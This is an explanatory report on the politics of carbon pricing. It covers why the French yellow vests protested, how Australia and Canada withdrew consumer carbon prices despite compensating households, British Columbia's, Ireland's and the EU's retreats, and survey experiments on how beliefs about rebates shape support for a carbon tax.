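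*Les Gilets jaunes, anti-écologistes*, a research review by Levain, Persico and colleagues, cites a face-to-face survey of 2,000 voters chosen at random from the electoral rolls in the southern region of Occitanie. Supporters of the yellow vests owned no more cars than other people and drove no more, though more of their vehicles ran on diesel. This complicates the idea that car dependence drove the movement. Perhaps support was higher in areas where people drive long distances, but not among the individuals who drive the most, or perhaps Occitanie differs from the rest of the country.

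In *Territoires, bien-être et politiques publiques*, Algan, Malgouyres and Senik compared how French municipalities had changed before the protests. Between 2010 and 2015, employment fell by 2.3 percentage points in places that had a yellow-vest event and by 1.9 points elsewhere. Events were also more common where local taxes had risen faster, and where a food shop, secondary school or maternity ward had closed. Places that had lost services and were now more than an hour's drive from a fully equipped town were 50 per cent more likely than others to have an event. They stress that these are associations, and the difference in employment is small. But residents who must drive further because local services have closed have a practical reason to resent a higher fuel tax.

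Algan, Beasley and colleagues (2019), in *Qui sont les Gilets jaunes et leurs soutiens*, studied supporters of the movement using the political trust survey run by the Paris research centre CEVIPOF. Supporters had very low life satisfaction, whatever their views on how to improve things. Most had voted for the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen or the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon in 2017, or had abstained. They criticised the state more radically than either candidate's electorate, but held middling views on questions such as tolerance of minorities. Opposition to the fuel tax thus united voters who disagreed about much else, whereas in Washington State ideology predicted most of the difference between precincts.

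The yellow vests shared some of their pessimism and distrust with the rest of the country. In L'ObSoCo's *Qui sont les gilets jaunes, leurs soutiens et leurs opposants* (2019), an online survey of 4,000 people, 83 per cent of yellow vests thought future generations would be less happy than their own, compared with 76 per cent of the population. CREDOC found distrust of other people five points higher among yellow vests than on average. These surveys took place after the protests began, so they can't show how far disappointment led people to join and how far the conflict deepened it.

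### Climate policy or unfairness?

Some environmental groups initially saw the movement as hostile to climate policy, and Donald Trump welcomed it for that reason. France had already seen a similar revolt by the *Bonnets rouges* (red caps), whose 2013 protests in Brittany forced the government to abandon a green tax on lorries. The yellow vests' first demands also fit this reading, since Ludosky's petition and Drouet's call both asked for cheaper fuel, and a carbon price makes fuel more expensive.

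The sociologist Pierre Merle (2019), in *Sentiment d'injustice et révolte sociale*, argues instead that unfair taxation and ill-suited ecological policy together set off the revolt. At the start of 2018, France had replaced its wealth tax with a narrower tax on real estate, sparing shares and other financial assets. In the same year, changes to fuel duty were due to raise an extra 3.7 billion euros. The government pointed to a bonus for replacing old cars and a voucher for energy bills as compensation for households, but a Senate committee calculated that spending on the two would grow by only 181 million euros, or about 5 cents in direct help for each extra euro of duty.

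Rogissart and colleagues note that this was a change from 2016, when the government had set 4 billion euros of tax relief against the carbon tax. Three-quarters of that went to businesses. Households got the rest as lower VAT on energy renovations, which did little for tenants with long drives to work. In 2018, the government also intended the revenue to help reduce the deficit. Jason Bordoff, who directed Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, warned against treating the protests as a verdict on carbon taxes, because people already saw Macron as favouring the rich.

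There is little survey evidence that the yellow vests opposed climate action in principle. In the Occitanie survey, supporters of the movement were about as likely as respondents overall to think climate change was real (88 per cent, compared with 90) and to want it to be a political priority (74 per cent, compared with 73). In a separate survey of 5,500 yellow vests recruited through Facebook, 8 per cent named the environment as the most important issue for France, the same share as in the general population. More named purchasing power (25 per cent) or inequality (24 per cent), and only 9 per cent named taxes.

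The most direct evidence on motives comes from interviews with 1,477 people at blockades and demonstrations between November 2018 and April 2019. In 927 open answers about the fuel tax, fewer than 3 per cent of respondents objected to environmentalism or to the tax as such. Many suspected that the government was using ecology as a pretext to raise money. Twenty per cent called the tax unjust because it fell on people who were already struggling and spared big polluters. That complaint was at least partly accurate, since airlines and hauliers had exemptions.

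These answers are weaker evidence than they look. Levain and colleagues warn that critics were accusing the movement of being anti-environmental at the time, so protesters had a reason to sound green. One in five is also a minority, even if distrust of the government's motives is related to unfairness. Supporters were also deeply divided, which the average does not show. The Occitanie survey identified one consistently pro-environment group, 12.5 per cent of supporters, and another that rejected the energy transition. Thirty-five per cent of yellow vests there said they could never vote for the Greens, compared with 29 per cent of the general sample.

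Environmental themes were marginal on the movement's Facebook pages before 17 November and became more prominent afterwards, partly in reply to critics. During 2019 the movement shifted to the left, far-right leaders lost influence, and some groups marched with climate activists under the slogan "end of the world, end of the month: same fight". In Brittany, 400 yellow vests joined a protest against a gas power station. But the people still protesting in spring 2019 were a small and politically unusual part of the November crowd, so their alliances are weak evidence of why the others had come.

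Overall, the evidence suggests that unfairness and distrust explain the protests better than hostility to climate action does. Protesters might still have rejected a fairer fuel tax. Demands for climate action also appeared throughout the *Grand débat*, according to the think tank Iddri, but people who want action don't always support paying for it. Many Americans who wanted action did not support a fee of even a dollar a month.

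Turnout at the protests doesn't show what the majority would have accepted. Even on 17 November, the official count was less than half a per cent of the population. The larger figures for public support don't show it either, because the 56 per cent who backed or sympathised with the movement in CREDOC's survey were surveyed after the government had dropped the tax increase. By then they could have been supporting higher wages, more referendums or Macron's resignation.

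The protests show how strongly a minority felt. Earlier demonstrations against Macron's policies had drawn up to several hundred thousand people, but none of those policies changed. The yellow vests won by blocking roads for weeks, and they had wide public sympathy despite the violence. A survey or referendum would have counted each protester the same as someone who mildly favoured the tax.

They were also reacting to one particular design, a steep increase with almost no new compensation, in a year of expensive oil and soon after a tax cut for the rich. Douenne and Fabre note that about half of the French public accepted an unspecified carbon tax increase in surveys before and after the movement, although only 10 per cent approved of a tax with an equal dividend in their own survey in early 2019. Presidential candidates hardly mentioned the tax in 2022, so voters had no chance to judge another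 version.

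## Carbon prices withdrawn or postponed: Australia, Canada, Ireland and the European Union

The yellow vest protests, which no party had organised, stopped a tax increase within three weeks, but the French carbon tax itself survived. Australia and Canada abolished carbon prices that households were already paying, after years of campaigning by opposition parties. As war in the Middle East pushed up oil and gas prices in 2026, Ireland cut part of its carbon tax and six EU governments wanted a second delay to ETS2. Australia and Canada had both compensated most households, so they are a good test of whether compensation protects a carbon price.

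### Australia: "no carbon tax"

Both main Australian parties promised emissions trading at the 2007 election. That agreement ended in December 2009, when Liberal MPs replaced their leader, Malcolm Turnbull, with Tony Abbott by a single vote. Turnbull had backed the Labor government's emissions trading bill, which Abbott opposed. The bill then failed in the Senate. *Backlash Against Carbon Pricing in Australia and Canada* (Logg-Scarvell, 2025) explains that the Greens thought the bill was too weak, while the Liberals and their National Party allies thought it would hurt the economy.

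Five days before the August 2010 election, the Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, said, "There will be no carbon tax under the government I lead." Labor lost its majority and could govern only with the support of the Greens and independents, and the Greens wanted a carbon price. From July 2012, large emitters paid 23 Australian dollars a tonne. Legally, the scheme was emissions trading with a fixed price for the first three years, after which the market would set the price. Gillard did not object to people calling it a tax, which she later said was a mistake.

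Abbott promised to "axe the tax" and swore a "blood oath" to repeal it. According to Logg-Scarvell, he said that the price would wipe the steel town of Whyalla off the map, and the National Party's Barnaby Joyce warned of a 100-dollar leg of lamb. Protests peaked in August 2011, almost a year before anyone paid, when a convoy of lorries and several thousand people converged on Parliament House in Canberra. Abbott and the radio presenter Alan Jones spoke there, in front of sexist placards attacking Gillard. Mining and business associations opposed the price too, but mostly through formal consultations.

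Logg-Scarvell concludes that politicians led the opposition but that the public anger was real. The order of events supports this, since Abbott began campaigning against carbon pricing in 2009 and the protests followed in 2011, whereas in France the protests came first. The broken promise also gave people a reason to object besides cost, so even voters who would have been better off under the policy could resent having been misled about it.

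### Compensation that people did not connect with the price

Most voters were probably no worse off. The Australian Treasury expected the carbon price to cost the average household 9.90 dollars a week and the compensation to be worth 10.10. More than half of the revenue went to households. The government raised pensions and benefits, and lifted the tax-free threshold from 6,000 to 18,200 dollars. It also exempted petrol for private cars, so drivers did not pay the carbon price at the pump.

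The government then did little to link the money to the policy that paid for it. Its 2012 television advertisements promoted a "household assistance package" without mentioning a carbon price. Tax cuts reached workers as slightly higher take-home pay, which is easy to miss or to credit to an employer. Logg-Scarvell thinks the failure to link the money to the policy probably contributed heavily to the scheme's collapse. Logg-Scarvell adds that the help for industry backfired because critics said firms were getting too many concessions.

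The cost was easier for households to see than the compensation, which they had to work out for themselves. Power stations in eastern Australia emitted roughly 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so a carbon price of 23 dollars a tonne added about 2 cents to a kilowatt-hour, or nearly a tenth of what households paid. The Liberal government of New South Wales had electricity companies print on their bills an estimate of how much the carbon price and green energy schemes were adding.

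Electricity was also a bad place to add a new charge. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, found that electricity prices rose 70 per cent in real terms between June 2007 and December 2012, mainly because of spending on poles and wires. The carbon price began in July, when regulators usually change electricity prices. Household electricity prices rose 15.3 per cent that quarter, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. The carbon price accounted for perhaps two-thirds of that rise, but customers had no way to separate its effect from the other increases.

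### What the price did to bills and emissions

The most careful early estimate of the carbon price's effects is O'Gorman and Jotzo (2014), *Impact of the carbon price on Australia's electricity demand, supply and emissions*. They found that the price raised electricity costs by about 10 per cent for households and 15 per cent for industry. In the two years it was in force, emissions from the eastern power market were 8.2 per cent lower than in the two years before. Most of that decline had other causes, such as rooftop solar panels and the closure of an aluminium smelter. They attributed 11 to 17 million tonnes of it to the carbon price over the two years, or about 3 to 6 per cent of the market's emissions each year.

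Even that range may slightly overstate the policy's effect. Hydroelectric companies knew that the price might not last, so they ran down their reservoirs while they could earn more from the water, and some of the coal power they displaced came back later. On the other hand, investors had little reason to build wind farms in response to a price that the likely next government had promised to abolish. The threat of repeal made the policy look less effective than a secure price of the same size would have been, and opponents could then say that it achieved little.

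The Coalition of Liberals and Nationals won the September 2013 election with 90 of 150 seats. The vote was not only about the carbon price, because Labor had changed leaders twice in three years and its new leader, Kevin Rudd, also promised to end the fixed price early and move to a lower market price. Abbott could not repeal the law until newly elected senators took their seats, and the Senate passed the repeal on 17 July 2014. Logg-Scarvell misdates the repeal to 2013, the year of the election. In the quarter after the repeal, household electricity prices fell by 5.1 per cent, the largest quarterly fall since the Bureau of Statistics began the series in 1980.

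Abbott kept most of the tax cuts and benefit increases. This left households better off than under the carbon price or if it had never existed, since they kept the compensation and no longer paid the cost. It also gave voters who noticed the compensation little reason to defend the carbon price, because loss aversion can protect a dividend only if people expect to lose it when the tax is repealed.

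### Concern fell before anyone paid

Since 2006 the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, has asked Australians to choose among three statements on global warming. The strongest is that it is a serious and pressing problem and steps should begin now, even at significant cost. The middle one is that the effects will be gradual and low-cost steps are enough for now. The weakest is that no costly steps should be taken until there is more certainty.

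| Year of poll | Act now, even at significant cost | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 68% | Long drought |
| 2008 | 60% | Both main parties favour emissions trading |
| 2009 | 48% | Financial crisis; parliament debates the first bill |
| 2010 | 46% | Abbott now leads the opposition |
| 2011 | 41% | Gillard announces the carbon price |
| 2012 | 36% | Last months before the price begins |
| 2013 | 40% | Price in force |
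| 2014 | 45% | Last months before repeal |
| 2015 | 50% | No carbon price |
| 2017 | 54% | No carbon price |
| 2019 | 61% | No carbon price |
| 2022 | 60% | Labor returns to power |

Support for costly action fell by 32 points, nearly half, in six years and took another seven to recover most of the loss. The carbon tax dispute, which people often blame for the fall, fits the dates only in part. Support had already dropped 20 points by the 2009 poll, which took place before Abbott became leader and before Gillard's promise. The financial crisis is a more likely cause of that drop. Support fell a further ten points between 2010 and 2012, during the dispute over Gillard's carbon price.

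The lowest figure, 36 per cent, comes from a poll taken about three months before the price began. Support then rose during both years in which people were paying. This suggests that the argument over the cost, rather than the cost itself, had turned people against climate action, and that daily life under the price was milder than Abbott had predicted. Whyalla survived, and lamb did not cost 100 dollars. Public opinion also tends to move against government policy, a pattern political scientists call thermostatic, which could explain why support kept rising under governments that did little about the climate.

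Lowy's strongest statement combines concern with readiness to pay, so a fall in the share choosing it can mean less of either. Between 2006 and 2012 the share choosing the middle statement rose from 24 to 45 per cent, while the share choosing the weakest rose from 7 to 18. Most of the change was therefore towards cheaper action rather than towards doing nothing.

The recovery didn't bring back a carbon price that households could see. According to Logg-Scarvell, officials had quietly prepared another system, the Safeguard Mechanism, but left it almost unused because they feared a backlash. It sets emission limits for large industrial sites. Labor strengthened it after winning power in 2022, and it became the country's main climate policy. By then 60 per cent of Australians told Lowy they favoured action even at significant cost, but no government had offered them a policy that charged them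 directly.

### Canada: a charge with a cheque

Canada's government tried to avoid Australia's mistake by making the compensation separate and explicit. The Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act of 2018 set a national minimum carbon price, which Ottawa collected only in provinces whose own systems fell short. The federal system combined a charge on fuel bought by households and small firms with a separate scheme for large industrial emitters. The fuel charge began in April 2019 at 20 Canadian dollars a tonne and reached 80 dollars in April 2024, or 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol. About 90 per cent of the proceeds went back to households in the province that had paid them, in amounts based on family size, not income.

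At the 2024 rate, a family of four in Alberta received a carbon rebate of 1,800 dollars a year. A family with two cars that each burned 2,000 litres of petrol a year and a house that used 2,800 cubic metres of gas would have paid a carbon charge of about 704 dollars on the petrol and 427 on the gas, or 1,131 in all. The remaining 669 dollars could cover the sales tax on the charge and the higher price of food and other goods. A family would have had to use a great deal of fuel to pay more than it received.

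Politicians still fought over it from the start. According to Logg-Scarvell, federal and provincial governments had briefly agreed on climate policy, but the agreement collapsed as conservatives won power in the provinces. Ontario and Alberta dismantled their own carbon prices and then challenged the federal one in court. Canada's Supreme Court upheld it in 2021. A convoy inspired by the yellow vests also protested against the tax, immigration policy and delays to oil pipelines.

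In Ontario, much depended on how the carbon cost was presented. The province's abandoned permit market had added about 4.3 cents to a litre of petrol, and the federal charge that replaced it added 4.4 cents but came with a rebate. Premier Doug Ford made petrol stations display stickers with the new figure. It was the correct rate for a charge of 20 dollars a tonne, although Logg-Scarvell calls it erroneous, but the stickers were misleading because they left out the rebate. A court later struck down the law requiring them because it forced station owners to express a political opinion. Ford had also won the 2018 election on a promise to scrap the permit market, so hiding the cost in the petrol price had not protected it from political attack.

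The Conservatives, the main opposition party, campaigned against the fuel charge in 2019 under Andrew Scheer and lost. In 2021, under Erin O'Toole, they proposed a smaller carbon price of their own and lost again. Pierre Poilievre became leader in 2022 and made "axe the tax" the party's main slogan. That year, Canadian inflation peaked above 8 per cent and petrol passed two dollars a litre. Hostility to the charge then grew, but because the new leader and the high prices arrived together, it is hard to say which mattered more.

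### Two official answers to one question

Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer, an independent official who estimates the cost of policies for MPs, published one figure suggesting that Canadians gained from the carbon price and another suggesting that they lost.

The first calculation, which the office called fiscal, subtracted a household's rebate from what it paid in fuel charges, both directly and through the price of other goods. On that basis most households gained. The second, published alongside it in 2023, also counted the small losses in wages and investment income that occur because a carbon price makes some industries less profitable. With those losses included, most households would be worse off by 2030. The government quoted the first result, and Poilievre quoted the second.

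In April 2024 the office admitted that its second calculation had mistakenly included the effect of the industrial carbon price. Its correction that October greatly reduced the estimated losses, although the average household generally still had a net loss once economic effects were included.

The error drew most of the attention, but a deeper problem was that the office compared the charge with doing nothing in its place. Standards or subsidies that cut emissions by as much would also lower wages and profits, probably by more, and the estimate left out the costs of climate change itself. The second calculation was a fair estimate of what the charge costs, but it did not show whether voters would be better off with a different climate policy. More than 200 Canadian economists defended the charge in an open letter in 2024, but few voters are likely to have followed the argument in that much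 detail.

The effect on inflation was easier to establish. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said that each yearly increase in the charge added about 0.15 percentage points to inflation and that abolishing the charge would lower inflation by about 0.6 points for one year. The charge can't have caused more than a small part of the price rises that angered people so much in 2022.

Many Canadians did not know they were getting the money. At first it came through the yearly tax return, usually as a larger refund. When the government moved to quarterly deposits in 2022, some banks listed the deposits under vague labels. The government renamed the payment the Canada Carbon Rebate only in 2024, five years after the charge began. Logg-Scarvell judges that Canada explained the benefits better than Australia and that this helped its policy last longer, but a survey that followed the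 same Canadians over time found that many underestimated their rebates. Election results could explain just as well why Canada's policy lasted longer. Gillard's party lost the first election after its carbon price took effect, while Justin Trudeau's Liberals won the first two after theirs, both times with fewer votes than the Conservatives.

### The heating oil exemption and the end of the fuel charge

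In October 2023 Trudeau suspended the charge on home heating oil for three years. Only a small share of Canadian homes burn it, but many are in the Atlantic provinces, where the federal charge had taken effect that July and Liberal MPs feared for their seats. Heating oil costs more than natural gas, so its users had a real grievance, but the government had exempted the fuel that emits more CO2 for the same heat.

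The exemption damaged the case for the whole policy. The government had said that the rebate left most people better off, but then it exempted one group of voters because they could not afford the charge. Saskatchewan, where most homes use gas, stopped collecting the charge on home heating in January 2024. The left-wing New Democrats, who had supported carbon pricing, voted with the Conservatives for a motion to exempt all home heating. The motion failed, but the Liberals had very few allies left in defending the charge.

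Trudeau announced in January 2025 that he would resign. Mark Carney, an economist and former central banker who had long supported carbon pricing, succeeded him on 14 March and that day signed an order setting the rate at zero from 1 April. Parliament later repealed the charge. Inflation fell from 2.3 per cent in March to 1.7 per cent in April, largely because petrol was cheaper, in line with Macklem's estimate.

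The Liberals won the election of 28 April, but Donald Trump's tariffs and threats to annex Canada dominated the campaign, so the result is weak evidence of how voters felt about the carbon price. The lack of protest over the rebate is more informative. Families were about to lose up to 1,800 dollars a year. If loss aversion had made them want to keep the money, some party should have found it worthwhile to defend the rebate, but none of the larger ones tried very hard. The last payment went out six days before the vote, so nobody had missed a payment by then, but no movement to restore the rebate emerged afterwards either. People who had not noticed the rebate could not feel its loss, and others may have thought they were paying more than they got back.

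### Why the industrial price stayed

Carney kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters. Each firm pays only for emissions above a benchmark for its industry and earns credits if it emits less. A plant that emits 100,000 tonnes against a benchmark of 80,000 pays for 20,000 tonnes. At the 2025 price of 95 dollars a tonne, that comes to 1.9 million dollars, or an average of 19 dollars for each tonne it emits. But every tonne it avoids still saves it the full 95 dollars, so it has almost the same incentive to cut emissions as under a full tax, at a fifth of the cost, and it has less to pass on to customers.

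This design kept the cost of the industrial price low for companies and made it nearly invisible to voters. Logg-Scarvell argues that separating the two systems also divided the potential opposition, since large companies with their own arrangement had no reason to pay for a campaign against the fuel charge. Many came to accept the industrial price, and some argued for keeping it, because they had planned investments around it. Washington State had kept BP's support in a similar way.

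The Canadian Climate Institute, a research body that favours carbon pricing, estimated in 2024 that industrial carbon pricing would deliver 20 to 48 per cent of Canada's emission cuts by 2030, and the fuel charge 8 to 14 per cent. Carney could therefore drop the charge that voters hated and keep the larger source of reductions. Poilievre promised to abolish both, which suggests that the industrial price survived partly because he lost.

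Québec's permit market covers road fuel, and drivers there kept paying for permits in the price of petrol after the federal charge ended elsewhere. They got no rebate, whereas the federal scheme had paid families back. The permit cost is less visible than the federal charge was, but that is not the only difference, since Québec has long been more favourable to climate policy than Alberta or Saskatchewan.

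### British Columbia: seventeen years of acceptance

British Columbia had the oldest broad carbon tax in North America. A centre-right government introduced it in July 2008 at 10 Canadian dollars a tonne, about 2.4 cents on a litre of petrol, and raised it in steps to 30 dollars by 2012. The law required the government to return all the money through cuts in income and business taxes and a credit for poorer households. To make this promise credible, the law included an unusual penalty, a 15 per cent cut in the finance minister's salary if the government failed to return the money.

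The first campaign to "axe the tax" came from the left-wing New Democrats, who opposed the tax in the provincial election of May 2009 and lost. The timing helped the government. Oil peaked at almost 150 US dollars a barrel in the month the tax began, then lost more than half its value by the end of the year, so petrol was cheaper when people voted than it had been before the tax.

*British Columbia's Revenue-Neutral Carbon Tax* (Murray and Rivers, 2015) reviewed research on the tax's first years. Studies estimated that emissions were 5 to 15 per cent lower than they would have been without the tax, and found almost no effect on the province's overall economy. The public opposed the tax at first but came to support it within a few years. Economists and campaigners around the world then cited the province as proof that voters get used to a carbon tax.

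British Columbia's carbon tax ended on 1 April 2025, the same day as the federal charge. In 2017 the New Democrats, newly in government, had dropped the guarantee to return all the revenue, and the rate had since risen to 80 dollars a tonne to match the federal schedule. In September 2024, a month before an election in which a resurgent Conservative party promised to abolish the tax, Premier David Eby said the province would drop it if the federal government no longer required one. Eby's party kept power with 47 of 93 seats.

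People's acceptance of a 30-dollar tax that came with tax cuts doesn't show that they accepted an 80-dollar tax without them. Nobody can say whether the original version would have survived the national campaign. The case qualifies the evidence from Washington that people come to support a carbon price once they are paying it. Nearly 17 years of experience did not protect this tax when the rate had risen, energy was expensive and a large party had promised to remove it.

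### Ireland: a schedule interrupted

Ireland has taxed carbon since 2010. In 2020 parliament wrote yearly increases into law, mostly of 7.50 euros a tonne, to bring the tax to 100 euros in 2030. This was meant to avoid a political fight over the increase in each new budget. The government also committed the extra revenue to home insulation, welfare payments for people at risk of fuel poverty, and greener farming. These uses are close to what focus groups elsewhere in Europe say they want.

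The schedule held through the 2022 energy crisis but not through the 2026 one. In the October budget the government cut the carbon tax on heating fuels and paused the increases on petrol and diesel. An increase of 7.50 euros adds about 2 cents to a litre of petrol and 2.5 cents to a litre of diesel, including value-added tax. The war had moved fuel prices by far more than that, as the oil price had in France in 2018. But the government could not control the oil price, and the carbon tax was one of the few parts of the fuel price it could change by itself.

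The two largest parties in the government, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, had passed the schedule with the Greens. The Greens lost all but one of their seats in the 2024 election and left office, so by 2026 no party in the cabinet had the carbon tax as its main cause. Committing the revenue to popular purposes had not been enough to keep the increases going. A pause is far less than Australia's repeal, and the government may resume the increases once fuel gets cheaper, though France's pause has so far lasted eight years.

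### The European Union: a price postponed before anyone paid

The dispute over ETS2 began well before households could see any cost. Fuel suppliers have had to hold a permit and report their emissions since January 2025, but they don't have to buy allowances until the system is fully in operation, according to the Climate Secretariat's Irish fact sheet *EU Emissions Trading System 2* (2025). Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026) explains that governments postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 as part of a deal on the EU's climate target for 2040, because they feared that higher energy prices would hit poorer households hardest.

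Then the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. EUalive's *European Council* reported from the October summit that Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary, backed by Greece and Italy, had asked to delay ETS2 until 2030. They argued that the war had transformed Europe's energy market. The Nordic countries wanted ETS2 to start as soon as possible, and Spain, France, Portugal and the Netherlands were sceptical of another delay. The leaders were so divided that they nearly failed to agree on a joint text.

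Leaders at the EU summit settled on asking the European Commission to update its assessment of ETS2's effects, and left the date unchanged. Three days earlier, the Czech prime minister, Andrej Babiš, had said that his country definitely wanted a delay. According to Domácí Politika's *Babiš odklad ETS 2 neuhájil, summit Komisi uložil jen novou prověrku* (2026), Babiš secured only the review and presented a one-year delay to the EU's methane rules as the trip's success.

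Ministers had already softened ETS2 on 9 October, when they approved a larger safeguard against high prices. According to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026), the reserve can now release 40 million extra allowances, instead of 20 million, when the allowance price passes 45 euros. ETS2 will cover roughly a billion tonnes a year, so one release would add about 4 per cent to a year's supply. That should ease a brief spike, but it could not hold the price near 45 euros for long if drivers and homeowners were slow to give up fossil fuels.

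In November Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to reject further changes to ETS2. Plevák (2026) reports in *Osmička zemí EU odmítá další odklad ETS2* that on 23 November environment ministers from Denmark, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Sweden sent a joint letter against any delay. They cited the war as a reason for the carbon price. Europe had imported fossil fuels worth 340 billion euros in 2025, and rising prices since the closure of the strait had added another 127 billion. At 50 euros a tonne, ETS2 would collect about 50 billion euros a year, which would stay with European governments. Oren (2026), in *Eight EU countries push back against efforts to weaken carbon pricing*, notes that the eight accept a full review of the system but don't want it to become a pretext for rewriting the rules.

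A day after that letter, leaders of the four central European countries repeated their demand for a delay to 2030, according to Euronews' *Visegrad leaders demand delay to ETS2, piling pressure on EU's carbon market* (2026). They hoped to influence the summit of 26 and 27 November, but the European Council (2026) did not list ETS2 among the topics for that meeting. It listed the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, money for Ukraine and the leadership of the European Central Bank. The budget talks turned bitter and ended without a deal, as Euronews' *A lot of political theatre* (2026) reported. ETS2 is therefore still due to start in 2028. National leaders can't change that date by themselves, because it is set in law. Only the Commission can propose an amendment, and ministers and the European Parliament would both have to agree to it. The updated assessment will be the six governments' next chance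 to press for a change.

The two camps differ in what their drivers already pay for carbon. Of the eight countries that signed the letter, all but the Netherlands and Spain have a national carbon price on motor fuel. None of the six that want or support a delay charges drivers more than a token amount. Clean Energy Wire reports that, according to the magazine Der Spiegel, Merz's letter was motivated more by competition than by concern for the climate, because German companies have paid a national carbon price since 2021 and would remain at a disadvantage while their neighbours paid nothing. Merz had been much less firm in February, when he said the EU should be "very open" to revising or postponing its existing emissions trading system if it harmed industry.

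Free riding explains this dispute better than it explained the votes in Washington or Switzerland. Governments that already charge for carbon want others to do the same, while those that don't would like to wait. But domestic politics would lead to the same positions. ETS2 would mostly replace a charge Germans already know, but it would be a new cost for Poles, whose energy is already expensive and many of whom still heat with coal. Germany is under domestic pressure too, since it has frozen its own carbon price for 2027 at the 2026 level.

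### Who led the opposition, and what people noticed

| | Who led the opposition | Energy prices at the time | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Main opposition party, joined by industry and radio presenters | Electricity bills had been rising for five years | Tax cuts and benefits, seldom linked to the price | Abolished after two years |
| Canada | Main opposition party and provincial premiers | Petrol at a record in 2022 | Rebate that many people did not notice or underestimated | Fuel charge ended after six years; industrial price kept |
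| British Columbia | Left-wing opposition in 2009, right-wing in 2024 | Falling in 2009, high in the 2020s | Tax cuts until 2017, then mainly a credit for lower incomes | Survived in 2009, ended in 2025 |
| Ireland | The government withdrew by itself | High because of the war | Insulation, welfare and farming schemes | Cut for heating, paused for road fuel |
| European Union | National governments | High because of the war | Social fund and national spending, mostly still to come | Postponed from 2027 to 2028 |

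Industry was not the main force in any of these retreats. It came closest in Australia, where mining and business groups lobbied hard, but Abbott's party did the campaigning. Canada's largest emitters mostly accepted carbon pricing. Clean Energy Wire reported that German industry complained when governments postponed ETS2. Companies can often pass a carbon price on to customers and tend to mind uncertainty more than the charge, so a party that wants to fight one may not need their money. Poilievre and Abbott could campaign at little cost with a three-word slogan about a price that people saw every week.

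Energy prices were high nearly every time one of these governments withdrew or postponed a carbon price, and the one tax that survived a hard election, British Columbia's in 2009, did so after oil prices had collapsed. This suggests that high energy prices matter, but the evidence comes only from places that eventually gave way. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have taxed motor fuel for its carbon since the early 1990s and kept the tax through several oil shocks, and Germany raised its carbon price during the crisis of 2022 to 2024 after a one-year pause. High energy prices seem to make a carbon price vulnerable but not to determine whether it is withdrawn. That also depends on whether parties competing for office choose to attack it, as they did in Canada and mostly did not in Scandinavia.

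Compensation worked less well than economists had hoped, though none of the cases tried it under good conditions. In Australia and Canada, people faced the cost each time they paid for fuel or power, but the compensation came at a different time and in a different form. A rebate that everybody noticed might have saved the Canadian charge, or people who disliked the tax might have seen the deposit and still decided it could not be enough.

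## Experiments on information, rebates and the word "tax"

Experiments can separate explanations that Canada's repeal can't, such as whether people overlooked the rebate or saw it and thought it too small. This is because researchers randomly assign who learns about a rebate, who qualifies for one and who sees a charge described as a tax.

### A dividend that most French people rejected

In February and March 2019, about three months after the yellow vests stopped France's fuel tax increase, Douenne and Fabre surveyed 3,002 French adults about a different plan (*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, 2020). It would raise the carbon tax by 50 euros a tonne and pay every adult 110 euros a year. Respondents read that the price of petrol would rise by 11 cents a litre, diesel by 13 cents a litre, and gas for heating by 13 per cent. Ten per cent approved of the plan, 70 per cent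 disapproved, and the rest did not know or would not say.

Most respondents expected the plan to work out badly in every way the survey asked about.

| Belief about the plan | Yes | No | Other answers | Researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My household would gain | 14% | 64% | 22% expected no effect | 70% of households would gain |
| The poorest households would gain | 19% | 60% | 21% did not know | They would gain on average |
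| It would reduce pollution and fight climate change | 17% | 66% | 18% did not know | French emissions would fall by 0.8% |

Douenne and Fabre used national surveys of household spending, driving and housing to calculate the real gains. The average gain, adjusted for household size, was 24 euros a year, whereas respondents expected to lose an average of 89 euros. The calculation slightly overstates the gains, because it counts money saved by driving less but leaves out the value of the trips people gave up. But even assuming that nobody cut their fuel use, 77 per cent of respondents had underestimated what they would get.

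Their other two beliefs are harder to call mistakes. Douenne estimated that if France had paid equal transfers alongside its tax increases of 2016 to 2018, a quarter of the poorest tenth of households would still have lost more than 32 euros a year. The median household in the richest tenth would have lost less than that. Doubts about the climate benefit were also reasonable, since a cut of 0.8 per cent in one country's emissions does little by itself. Respondents did expect drivers to respond to prices, and their predictions of fuel savings were close to economists' estimates for transport and too high for heating.

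### What believing in a gain does to support

People who expected to gain from the plan were more likely to approve of it, but they may have expected a gain because they already liked it. To test whether the belief itself changes opinions, Douenne and Fabre described a second plan, which paid the dividend only to people below an income limit, and varied the limit at random. The random limit affected whether people expected to gain but was otherwise unrelated to what they thought of carbon taxes.

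Consider someone who earns more than 35 per cent of adults. This person had an equal chance of seeing a plan for the poorest 30 per cent, which would pay them nothing, or a plan for the poorest 40 per cent, which would pay them 270 euros a year. Chance alone decided whether they qualified, so any difference in average opinion between people who qualified and similar people who did not must come from the plans. The effect of the belief is then:

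effect of believing = (difference in acceptance between the two groups) ÷ (difference in the share who expect not to lose)

Suppose that qualifying raises acceptance by 7 points and the share who expect not to lose by 14. If the plan changes opinions only by changing that belief, then people who stop expecting a loss become 50 points more likely to accept it (7 divided by 14). The actual estimate was 57 points, and a separate test using predictions of each household's gain or loss gave 52. In their later summary, Douenne and Fabre put the effect at about 50 points.

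This figure overstates how many people would actively back the tax, because "acceptance" includes everyone who did not say no. For outright approval, Douenne and Fabre's *Online Appendix — Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* gives an effect of roughly 35 points. The method also assumes that missing out on the dividend affects acceptance only by changing how much people expect to gain or lose. Someone who gets nothing while a slightly poorer neighbour gets 360 euros may also reject the plan as unfair, and the calculation would wrongly count that reaction as an effect of beliefs about personal gains or losses.

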